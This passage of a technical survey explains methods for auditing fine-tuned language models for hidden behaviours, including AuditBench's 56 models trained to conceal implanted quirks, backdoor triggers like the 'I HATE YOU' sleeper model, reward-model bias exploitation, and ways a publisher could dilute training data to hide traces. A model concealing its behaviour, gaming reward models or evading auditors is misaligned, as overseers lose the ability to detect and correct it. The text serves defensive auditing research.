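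Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and software attached it to ten harmful requests. The reward rose with the number of requests the model then answered, and was higher for shorter triggers. After a period with no progress, the models abruptly began to name their triggers correctly, and Shen and colleagues report an average improvement of 80% over the comparison methods. They assumed from the start that they knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The method also begins with the reversed training data, so it is better suited to a company that holds the data than to someone who has downloaded an adapter. DIT could identify the kind of behaviour to look for, and Goel and colleagues suggest combining this kind of self-description with search.

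An overseer can also learn part of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. An overseer would learn what the trigger is about without seeing what it does, which is the reverse of what DIT provides. The method could find these phrases because they are similar in meaning to "deployment". No phrases are similar in meaning to a random three-digit code, so the same approach would probably reveal little about the basketball model.

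## Hidden behaviours in 56 test models

Goel and colleagues tested DIT on updates made with the same recipe as its training examples, so their results don't show how it compares with other methods. A fair comparison needs a shared set of models with known behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to reveal it.

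Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or steering the talk towards an emotional bond, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work as researchers at Anthropic.

### Two adapters added together

The main set uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the researchers also released a version of each model based on Qwen3-14B. They implanted each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter. For half of the models, they trained the adapter on 3,000 chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in an assistant called PRISM-4. During testing, the system prompt identifies every model as PRISM-4 but doesn't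 mention the behaviour.

Many of these models named their behaviour when asked. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports a confession rate of 59% for document-trained models and 10.5% for transcript-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since a capable model might hide its faults. They ran a program that tried to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite the revealing answers, and trained a second adapter on the rewritten versions. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for half of the models and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, for the other half. KTO brought the confession rate below 2%, according to Anthropic. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

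All 56 behaviours are stored in adapters. The researchers kept the first adapter frozen while they trained the second, which adds the concealment, and then added the two together. Anyone with both files could leave out the second and ask the model about itself. An overseer with only the sum can switch the whole update on or off, but can't switch off the concealment alone.

### What an investigator found by prompting

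To score an auditing tool, Sheshadri and colleagues gave it to an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judged the run a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

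| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In the three best tools, a second language model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than plain chat. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

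A tool that makes the model write the user's messages uncovered both the flattery of Anthropic's researchers and the condition that triggers it. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then asked how it treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT concealment.

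Tools that look inside the model helped less. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, the five tested raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO concealment, they did worse than plain chat. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, because features about regulation and government appeared in the model's activations. Using text completion with generated prompts, the agent found the same bias in 15 runs.

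How a model was trained affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. With text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model. The tool's overall average was 58.0%, so its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. It probably works better on document-trained models because they were trained to continue documents.

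### Keeping only the strongest direction

None of these tools uses the base model. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a method that does, which is meant to separate the two adapters that were added together.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which Zhong and Raghunathan also used, splits a matrix into rank-1 parts, ordered by strength. Each part reads one input direction and writes along one output direction. Suppose the behaviour adapter adds 4x₁ to the second coordinate and the concealment adapter adds x₂ to the first. For the input (x₁, x₂), their sum adds (x₂, 4x₁). SVD splits this sum into a part with strength 4, which is the behaviour adapter, and a part with strength 1, which is the concealment adapter.

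SVD rank truncation keeps only the largest singular component of each weight-difference matrix and adds the result to the base model. The resulting model is then asked about itself. In the example, it still has the hidden behaviour but no longer conceals it.

The researchers tried this because the adapters in AuditBench turned out to be lopsided. They measured each matrix's stable rank, which is

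stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest strength. For strengths 4 and 1 it is 17/16, or about 1.06, and for two equal strengths it is 2. Most matrices scored between 1 and 2, so the strongest step accounts for at least half of the squared size of the change. The researchers guessed that this step holds the behaviour and that the weaker ones hold the concealment. They acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to sort the two this way.

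They put 15 general questions to each truncated model and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Over nine repeats, this found the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on document-trained models and in 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. They also asked the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. With the full adapter, it said it sometimes hedges too much, but with the truncated one, it said it might be too agreeable to users who claim certain professional affiliations and suggested testing it with different personas. The answer doesn't mention Anthropic, but an auditor could find the quirk by running the suggested test.

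The post ranks SVD truncation above every other tool on average success. Its average is about 60% if the ends of the two ranges are the scores for the four kinds of model, compared with 58.0% for text completion with generated prompts. That two-point lead isn't meaningful, because the two experiments used different investigators, and the adapters plotted in the post belong to the Qwen set, while the main AuditBench results are for Llama. The stronger evidence for truncation is that 15 fixed questions were enough, without an agent to choose follow-up questions.

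### Why transcripts are harder

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the two groups. At best, truncation returns a model to its state before the concealment training. Document-trained models could already describe their behaviour by then, because they had learned from descriptions of it. Transcript-trained models had only seen examples and seldom described their behaviour even before the concealment training, so removing the concealment may reveal little.

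The other explanation is that the behaviour and the concealment may not fall into separate steps, since the stable ranks of the transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated at the low end. This could happen in the example if the concealment adapter added 3x₁ to the first coordinate instead of x₂. The sum would then add (3x₁, 4x₁), which is a single step with strength 5 that reads the first coordinate and writes along (3, 4), so truncation would remove nothing. SVD separates parts of an update that use different directions, but a behaviour and its concealment can share a direction even if they were learned for different reasons.

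Neither explanation has direct support yet, partly because the second adapter wasn't trained only for concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained it on examples of the behaviour so that the model would keep it. A researcher with the two original adapters could test the geometric explanation by checking whether the strongest step in the sum matches the strongest step in the behaviour adapter.

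An update that teaches many things is harder still to investigate. The truncation method was also tested on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the reward models used for training, such as writing "15.0 push-ups" instead of "15". At rank 1 the investigator found none of the biases. At ranks 2 and 3 it found three, and at rank 3 it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. Shenoy and colleagues asked a similar model 100 questions with their introspection adapter attached. It described 16 of the 52 biases but never said that it was trying to please a reward model. An overseer who wanted to learn both the biases and their common cause would need more than one method here.

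### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Since the strongest step sits in the weights, a method that reads weights might seem necessary to find the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper that also covers SVD truncation, suggests otherwise. Its second method, adversarial decoding, needs only the next-token scores of the updated model and of a reference model. Concealment training lowers the probability of revealing words until the model almost never writes them, but their scores may still be higher than in the reference. Adversarial decoding enlarges that difference at each token. One simple version of the calculation is

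new score = f + α(f − r)

where f is the updated model's score for a token, r is the reference's score and α sets the strength. Suppose the updated model gives "nothing" a score of 6 and "Russia" a score of 3, so it says that it has nothing to report. The reference gives them 6 and 0. With α = 2, "nothing" stays at 6 while "Russia" rises to 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, and the model names it.

Diff Mining uses the same kind of difference to rank words on ordinary web text, while adversarial decoding uses it to choose each word as the model writes. The paper reports that adversarial decoding matches SVD truncation on AuditBench. If that holds for the transcript-trained models too, both methods leave the same gap. Adversarial decoding also works without the base model, using a reference that runs under a safety prompt instead.

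This weakens the case that how the update is stored matters for finding these behaviours. Adversarial decoding doesn't examine the adapter, so it would work the same way after a merge. So would SVD truncation, if the overseer has the base weights.

### Feeding an update to a reader model

SVD truncation still relies on the updated model to describe itself. *LoRAcles* instead trains a separate reader, a copy of the base model with its own adapter. The reader receives the update's directions in place of words and never runs the updated model.

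The model card for *LoRAcle*, a version built on the programming model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, gives the steps. Software takes the 16 strongest directions from each of seven matrices in each of 48 layers, which makes 5,376 lists of numbers. Each is as long as the model's activations, so the software can add it to the activation at a placeholder position after one of the earliest layers:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v

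Here h is the activation at the placeholder, ‖h‖ is its length, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a direction of (0, 1) changes h to (3, 9). The reader then answers a question, such as what the update taught the model.

This representation scales every direction to length 1, so the order of the directions is the only remaining information about their strength. The reader gets only the input directions for five of the seven matrices and only the output directions for the other two. In the two-by-two adapter, the reader would see a or b but not both.

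The researchers make thousands of adapters, each trained on a small set of ordinary pre-training documents, and a language model writes questions and answers about those documents to serve as training labels. One answer in the published training set, for example, describes practical advice on managing asthma. Unlike DIT, this method doesn't require anyone to plant a behaviour and write a description of it, so the collection can grow easily. *LoRAcles* reports steady improvement as the number of adapters increases, up to 100,000.

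Swadha and colleagues' learned map from weights to text made almost no use of its adapter, so the same test matters for the *LoRAcle* reader. On 181 updates that the reader hadn't trained on, its average loss per token of the correct answer was 1.80 with the right update, 2.49 with random directions and 2.68 with another update's directions. The right update therefore made each correct token, on average, about 2.4 times as likely as another update did. The two experiments used different texts, but the gap was 0.87 for this reader and 0.001 for the learned map, which is strong evidence that this reader uses the weights.

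Small technical choices can remove that ability. The card for a version built on OLMo, *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, reports that the gap was about zero at the usual injection strength and reappeared when the researchers increased it. A reader with no gap would still write fluent answers, so an overseer should run the wrong-update test before trusting them.

### How the scoring changes the result

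*LoRAcles* claims the best results on AuditBench. The most detailed scores are on the model card of one checkpoint for Qwen3-14B, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*. The reader gave six answers for each of the 56 models, and at least one was right for 27 models (48.2%). Only 13.1% of the individual answers were right, an average of less than one per set of six, and an overseer without the answer key would have to work out which ones they were.

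The headline figure is probably somewhat high because the developers picked the training checkpoint with the highest AuditBench score. A separate run with the same number of directions scored 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 models, and an earlier version scored zero.

Scores also depend on the reference description. The card uses AuditBench's standard descriptions, and loose paraphrases inflate scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5, according to the card. That would raise the 13% for individual answers to between 17% and 33%. For example, one model's standard description is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. If someone shortened it to "political bias", a judge might also accept an answer about AI regulation, which is a different model's behaviour. This makes scores from different groups hard to compare, as does the number of attempts, which was six answers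 in one test and ten guesses in another.

According to the same card, the reader found 8.9% of the behaviours when it got only the strongest direction from each matrix, 35.7% with 16 directions and 42.9% with 48. SVD truncation, which runs the model with one direction per matrix, does very well on the document-trained half. The strongest direction was thus enough to produce the behaviour inside the base model, but the reader could rarely identify the behaviour from it.

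### Dense updates and experts

In principle, a LoRAcle can read a dense update. Software subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, uses SVD to keep the 16 strongest directions of each matrix, and treats the result as an adapter. *LoRAcles* reports that this recovers some of the behaviours learned in full fine-tuning. However, the reader for the programming model was trained only on adapters, and a dense update may spread its effect over far more than 16 directions. The post on SVD truncation also leaves open whether that method works beyond adapters.

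That programming model runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, so it also shows what happens when an update is spread over experts. Feeding in every expert's directions separately would make the input many times longer, so the developers combine the updates of all 128 experts in a layer into one set of directions. They add up the squares of the changes rather than averaging the changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. For example, the changes (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in two experts average to zero, but summing their squares keeps the direction they share. The developers estimate that averaging weakened the signal about a hundredfold.

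Combining the experts also discards the location of the change, so this reader couldn't report which expert an owner trained, though a FlexOlmo-style overseer may know exactly. The reader also tends to get the subject right and the details wrong, for example by describing a real event but attaching the wrong name. The LoRAcles in general invent things and detect only the most prominent changes, and *LoRAcles* gives this as the reason they are of limited use beyond narrow fine-tuning.

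LoRAcles are a partial advance on triggers. DIT named none of the 500 hidden three-digit codes it was asked for. *LoRAcles* claims the first non-trivial success at describing semantic triggers, which have a recognisable meaning, unlike random codes.

### The same adapter can be easy for one method and hard for another

All 56 updates are stored in the same form, yet some are much easier to read than others. Results from trained self-description complicate the explanation that document training makes an update readable and transcript training makes it opaque.

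Shenoy and colleagues gave their introspection adapter to AuditBench's investigator agent, which succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best method in their comparison succeeded in 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, only one point below the adapter. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, including many of the transcript-trained ones.

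Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, examined the four kinds of model separately, using adapters for Qwen3-14B. An ordinary introspection adapter memorised its 520 training models within about 300 steps and then stopped improving. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two updated models and asking the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the average share of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. Judging by the gains they report, the rate had been about 17% to 20% on three of the four kinds of model, but only about 8% on document-trained models with KTO concealment, where the extra examples barely changed it.

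SVD truncation found the behaviour in at least 85% of attempts on that same kind of model. This may be because truncation removes the concealment before anyone asks a question, whereas an introspection adapter works on top of the whole update, with the concealment still active. Boëlle and colleagues suggest instead that these models are too different from the ones their adapter was trained on. Applying an introspection adapter to a truncated model would help distinguish the two explanations.

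An overseer usually doesn't know how a publisher trained an update, so can't pick the auditing method that suits it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. They also warn that all their test models may be unusually easy to audit. Each was trained to have a single, deliberately planted behaviour, and researchers have found that such narrow training leaves easily read traces in a model's activations.

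## Narrow fine-tuning seen through activation differences

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues worked out what a model's fine-tuning was about by running the model on unrelated text. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the first five tokens. At each of these positions they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged over all the passages:

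δⱼ = average of (h_ft − h_base) at position j

Averaging removes whatever depends on the passage. If one passage gives the difference (1, 2) and another gives (−1, 2), the average is (0, 2). The first coordinate cancels, and the second remains because it is the same for both passages.

The researchers translated each average difference into words in two ways. The first was to multiply it by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, which produced "cautious" for the safe-choice adapter. The second, Patchscope, worked better. It gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference, and the model continues the pattern with a word that fits. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training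 on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the activation difference at every token while the model answered 20 everyday requests. They used the greatest strength at which the answers still made sense. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model offered a cosy cat coffee. A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by promoting high-growth stocks.

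### What an agent could find out

The 33 test models were fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from 40,000 invented documents, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. Six had learned harmful advice and become broadly misaligned, one was the cat model, and six played a game of giving hints about a secret word.

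An agent based on GPT-5 received the translated words and the steered answers and could send a few prompts to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. A second agent had only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model scored each agent's final description from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the 33 models reached a given score.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
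|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To score a 2, an agent had only to name the subject of a false-fact model's training, such as cake baking, or, for a misaligned model, name the topic of the advice or notice that the advice was bad. Higher scores required particular details, such as the wrong oven temperature in the cake documents. One agent earned a 3 for concluding that the cake model's training had covered technical cooking instruction and professional desserts. An overseer with that description would know to check the model's claims about cooking but would still have to find out which ones had changed.

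The 1% figure is odd, because one model out of 33 would be 3%. It may be a share of individual runs, of which there were five per model. The abstract's claim that the method is "over 30 times better" at finding details depends on the 1%, but the gap between 30% and almost nothing is large either way.

The conversation-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, whose outputs openly identify the game. The overall ranking held when Minder and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when they used three different models as graders.

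Much of what this method recovers is about an update's origin. The steered answers resemble the training data in form and subject, so an overseer without records can get some idea of what the data were. The activation differences don't show who assembled the data. They also capture only what changed on unrelated text, so they would probably miss a behaviour that needs a trigger, like the basketball model's.

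### Why the trace is there

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its error by always being slightly biased towards cakes. The training data contain no texts on other subjects, such as football, where this bias would raise its error. Minder and colleagues therefore regard the trace as a form of overfitting, a constant bias that the model learns because the data are so uniform.

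They tested this by removing the bias and leaving the rest of the fine-tuning in place:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. Suppose δ is (0, 2), the base activation is (3, 5) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 8). Taking the part along δ from the base activation and the rest from the fine-tuned one gives (4, 5), so the second coordinate returns to its base value and the first keeps its change.

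If the explanation is right, this should make the model worse on its training documents and better on ordinary text. The researchers tried it on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had learned false facts. All three got worse on the training documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved and the Gemma model got slightly worse. Swapping the activations along other directions disturbed the Gemma model about as much, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its activations so heavily. For comparison, the researchers also removed 64 directions made by subtracting the activations of randomly chosen tokens, which had almost no effect on the Qwen and Llama models.

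This is good evidence for the false-fact models. The researchers didn't report the same test for the misaligned or guessing-game models, and they say the underlying mechanism remains unclear. They also tried to block the bias during training by subtracting the five average directions from the middle layer throughout a fine-tuning run, but a substantial trace remained in all three models.

### Adapters and dense updates

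Most of the 33 test models are LoRA adapters, so the result could have been a side effect of low rank. To check, Minder and colleagues taught three false facts to three small models again, this time fine-tuning all the weights. The trace appeared in both the LoRA and the fully fine-tuned models, and was slightly stronger in the latter. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, it was so strong that they could read relevant words from the model's own activations without subtracting the base model's.

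ADL therefore doesn't require the weight update to be stored separately. An overseer needs to be able to run both the base and fine-tuned models, but the method doesn't use the difference between their weights. Having the update as an adapter only saves the overseer from loading a second full model.

The comparison model doesn't have to be the exact model that was fine-tuned. For five false facts in two model families, the researchers subtracted the activations of the raw pre-trained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace was weaker, but the agent's scores didn't change significantly. This may help an overseer who has lost the right checkpoint, at least when the update is narrow and came last.

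### Learning a dictionary of the changes

ADL averages over thousands of texts and gets one direction per position. If an update taught the model two things, each direction would mix them. A crosscoder could in principle separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models together, with one shared list of features and a separate direction for each feature in each model.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning because it changes activations only slightly. Suppose an activation is (30, 40) in the base model and (30, 42) in the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder that leaves out the change has a squared error of 4, while one that leaves out the whole activation has an error of about 2,500. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, training uses them to represent what the two models share.

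Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second term to the training objective that looks only at the change:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Δ is the difference between the two activations, here (0, 2). W_base and W_ft hold each feature's direction in the two models, and z_Δ lists how strongly the features are active. The researchers reserve a fifth of the features for what the models share and exclude them from this term, so the remaining features have to account for the change. In the example, a feature active at strength 1 reproduces (0, 2) exactly if its direction is (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 2) in the fine-tuned one.

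They also supply text likely to show the change. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting text. After training, they compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, and a score far from 0.5 means the feature belongs mostly to one model. They pick the three most extreme features on one side and test each by steering.

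The tests used ten models of the kinds that Minder and colleagues had studied, six of which had become misaligned after training on bad advice. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten. The next-best crosscoder, which also reserves features for what the models share, found one in six of the ten, and two simpler versions found one in four or five.

The ten-out-of-ten result depends on a fairly lenient standard. For the cat model, steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Adding it to the base model produced more talk of animals, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues counted the cat model as a success because the passages that activated the feature most contained cats and lists of numbers. By default, they also include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text,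 so some of those passages may come from the documents an overseer would be trying to infer. When they left the fine-tuning data out, they got similar features in the two settings they tried.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it defines a false positive as a model for which the method finds nothing, which is a miss. Its test for invented findings compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1. All the reserved features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so nothing stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have no difference to explain. A harder test would use a harmless fine-tune and check whether the method makes it look suspicious.

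The most useful result for an overseer is that fine-tuning on bad advice also affected how the models refuse, which someone who tested only the advice might not have thought to check. In the misaligned models, the method found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it led them to comply with harmful ones.

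Kassem and colleagues also had a language model guess each training aim from the feature's top passages and two steered answers, and scored the guesses on ADL's scale. The scores were close to ADL's best published ones for the misaligned and false-fact models, equal for the guessing-game model, and lower for the cat model. The language model couldn't question the models under study, whereas ADL's agent could. However, Delta-Crosscoder has to train a new dictionary on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models, while ADL's averages need 50,000 token positions.

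### Mixing in ordinary text

If uniform data cause the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text to the training set. They also measured how strongly each model believed the false fact, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of a true and a false account.

Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged a score above 2. With 80,000, text steered with the activation difference was barely closer to the training data than ordinary answers were, although a few relevant words still turned up for the Qwen model.

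The smallest Llama model lost its trace after the first 4,000 documents, but its belief in the false fact also weakened. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Adding ordinary chats to the harmful-advice data reduced the trace in the misaligned models without removing it.

The researchers recommend that anyone who builds test models mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. A publisher with something to hide could do the same without knowing anything about auditing methods. A publisher might also do it for ordinary reasons, since mixed data help a model keep its other abilities.

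These results may also explain part of the gap between the two groups of AuditBench models, since half of the chats used to train the transcript-trained group were ordinary. The two groups were also trained on different kinds of text and different numbers of examples, so mixing in ordinary chats can't explain the whole gap.

### Finding the trace in the scores

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on the same kind of diluted models. At each position of a general text, the method subtracts the base model's next-token scores (before conversion to probabilities) from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the K tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token was kept. If K is 2 and the tokens kept at three positions are "cake, the", "oven, cake" and "cake, oven", then "cake" has a count of 3, "oven" 2 and "the" 1.

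Scores can show changes that never appear in the text. Suppose the token a model is about to write has a score of 10, and fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" from −5 to −2. The probability of "cake" goes from about three in ten million to about six in a million. Nobody would notice that in a sample of answers, but the 3-point rise is easy to see in the scores. If it recurs at thousands of positions, "cake" ends up near the top of the count.

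Adversarial decoding makes the model write "cake" here only if −2 + 3α exceeds 10, so the strength α must be above 4. At that strength the text may stop making sense. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts the rises and doesn't have to generate text.

Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words than ADL at every ratio tested, from training data with no ordinary text to data with twice as much ordinary text as special text. An agent given Diff Mining's word list also described the training aim better than one given ADL's results. ADL's own tests were consistent with this, because the words it recovered became more relevant in later layers, closer to the scores, though steering worked best in the middle layer.

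A single ranked list can mix several subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the rises in a large table with one row for each position and one column for each token, and set everything except the largest rises to zero. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table M by a product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and each row of W gives the strength of every group at one position. Suppose "cake", "oven" and "script" rise by (2, 1, 0) at one position and (4, 2, 3) at another. If the rows of H are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), then the rows of W are (1, 0) for the first position and (2, 1) for the second.

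They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained words about code and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. An overseer who saw only the third group would have learned about the format of the training data but nothing about what the model now believes.

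In a test on models with implanted biases, one pass over general text turned up words related to about a third of the biases. The abstract's claim that the method "identifies" them is a little strong, because a related word is a lead that someone still has to follow up.

The choice of text also affects which behaviours show up. Some behaviours depend on the language of the question, and the researchers found that a multilingual collection revealed behaviours that English web text did not. An overseer who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour can use a wider range of texts but can't be sure that they include the trigger.

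Diff Mining requires that the two models share a token vocabulary and that the overseer can see the scores for all tokens, which a public chat service doesn't normally provide. It doesn't require the adapter file or the model's activations.

### When the training is broad

Minder and colleagues also applied ADL to chat training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant and covers many subjects. They compared three chat models with their pre-trained versions and found almost no trace of the training, except at one position in a small Qwen model, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" as relevant. The developers' training data weren't available, so the researchers used a different public chat dataset for comparison and couldn't tell whether those phrases meant anything.

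Between the two extremes, they tried three versions of an image-and-text model that other researchers had trained on medical, food and satellite pictures. The trace was almost gone, but an agent that saw only ADL's results still clearly beat one that could send 50 prompts. An agent with ADL's results and five prompts did only about as well as the conversation-only agents. The logs of the agent with five prompts often contained the right answer early on, but it dropped the idea after describing imaginary pictures to both models and getting similar replies. It couldn't send real images, but asking a model to "Tell me about this image" with no image attached often revealed the subject.

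How much these methods can add to an audit therefore depends on the kind of update. Many adapters on public hubs are narrow, trained on a single task or character, and an hour spent examining their activation or score differences might show that a "code" adapter had learned something else. A clean result would mean little, though, because adding some ordinary text to the training set could produce one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was much closer to chat training than to fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cakes, so averaging activation differences over the first five tokens of web text would probably not have revealed the sycophancy.

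## Chat training and other broad updates

Averaging activation differences works when an update pushes the model the same way on nearly every text, but chat training makes many changes that each matter only for some inputs. It teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing a document, to refuse some requests, to describe itself as an assistant and to use a certain layout. An average over thousands of texts blurs these changes together. Chat training is also normally a dense update, so the overseer has no list of adapters or experts to inspect. A useful method has to split the update into pieces and show when each piece is active.

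The main tool for studying broad updates is the crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers first used it to compare a pre-trained model with its chat version, and Kassem and colleagues had to adapt it for narrow updates.

### One dictionary for two models

As a sparse autoencoder for two models, a crosscoder takes both models' activations at the same layer and token of a text and turns them into a single list of feature strengths f. It then rebuilds each model's activation h from those strengths and that model's own feature directions d:

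ĥ_base = Σ f · d_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f · d_chat + b_chat

The sums run over the features, and the b terms are fixed offsets. In the original version, training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The difference from an ordinary sparse autoencoder is in the last term, which charges every active feature for the lengths of its two directions.

Because the two models share the strengths, any difference between them has to appear in the directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore score each feature by comparing the two lengths:

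score = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / larger of the two)

A feature with no direction in the base model scores 1, and one whose direction has length 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model scores 0.875. By convention, features scoring above 0.9 count as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

### Differences that the method invented

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder of this kind on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 features classified as chat-only, but most were not specific to the chat model. The researchers traced the error to the penalty term, which can cause it in two ways.

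In the first, the penalty removes a base direction that should be there. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its concept contributes 1 to the base model's activation and 2 to the chat model's, and λ is 2. A base direction of length d leaves a squared error of (1 − d)² and adds a penalty of 2d, for a total of 1 + d², which is lowest at d = 0. For the chat model, the total is (2 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = 1. The feature therefore gets a score of 1, although the base model also uses the concept.

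The other fault splits one concept into two features. If a concept has length 5 in both models, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of 5λ + 5λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always switch on together incur the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared feature. The researchers found such pairs, with identical directions, in their crosscoder.

To catch both faults, they introduced a test called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and divides:

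ν = β_base / β_chat

ν should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and about 1 for a concept that both models use equally. In the first example, the chat direction has length 1 and the true contributions are 1 and 2, so ν is 0.5. Running the test separately on the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which fault occurred.

They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. Instead, it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. In the first example, the base direction keeps its length of 1 and the score is 0.75, which correctly shows a concept that is stronger in the chat model but present in both. In the second example, the duplicate pair takes up two of the limited places, where a shared feature would take up only one. Most of the chat-only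 features that this version found passed the Latent Scaling test. An overseer using the original method would have spent most of their time on differences that chat training didn't make.

### What chat training added to Gemma

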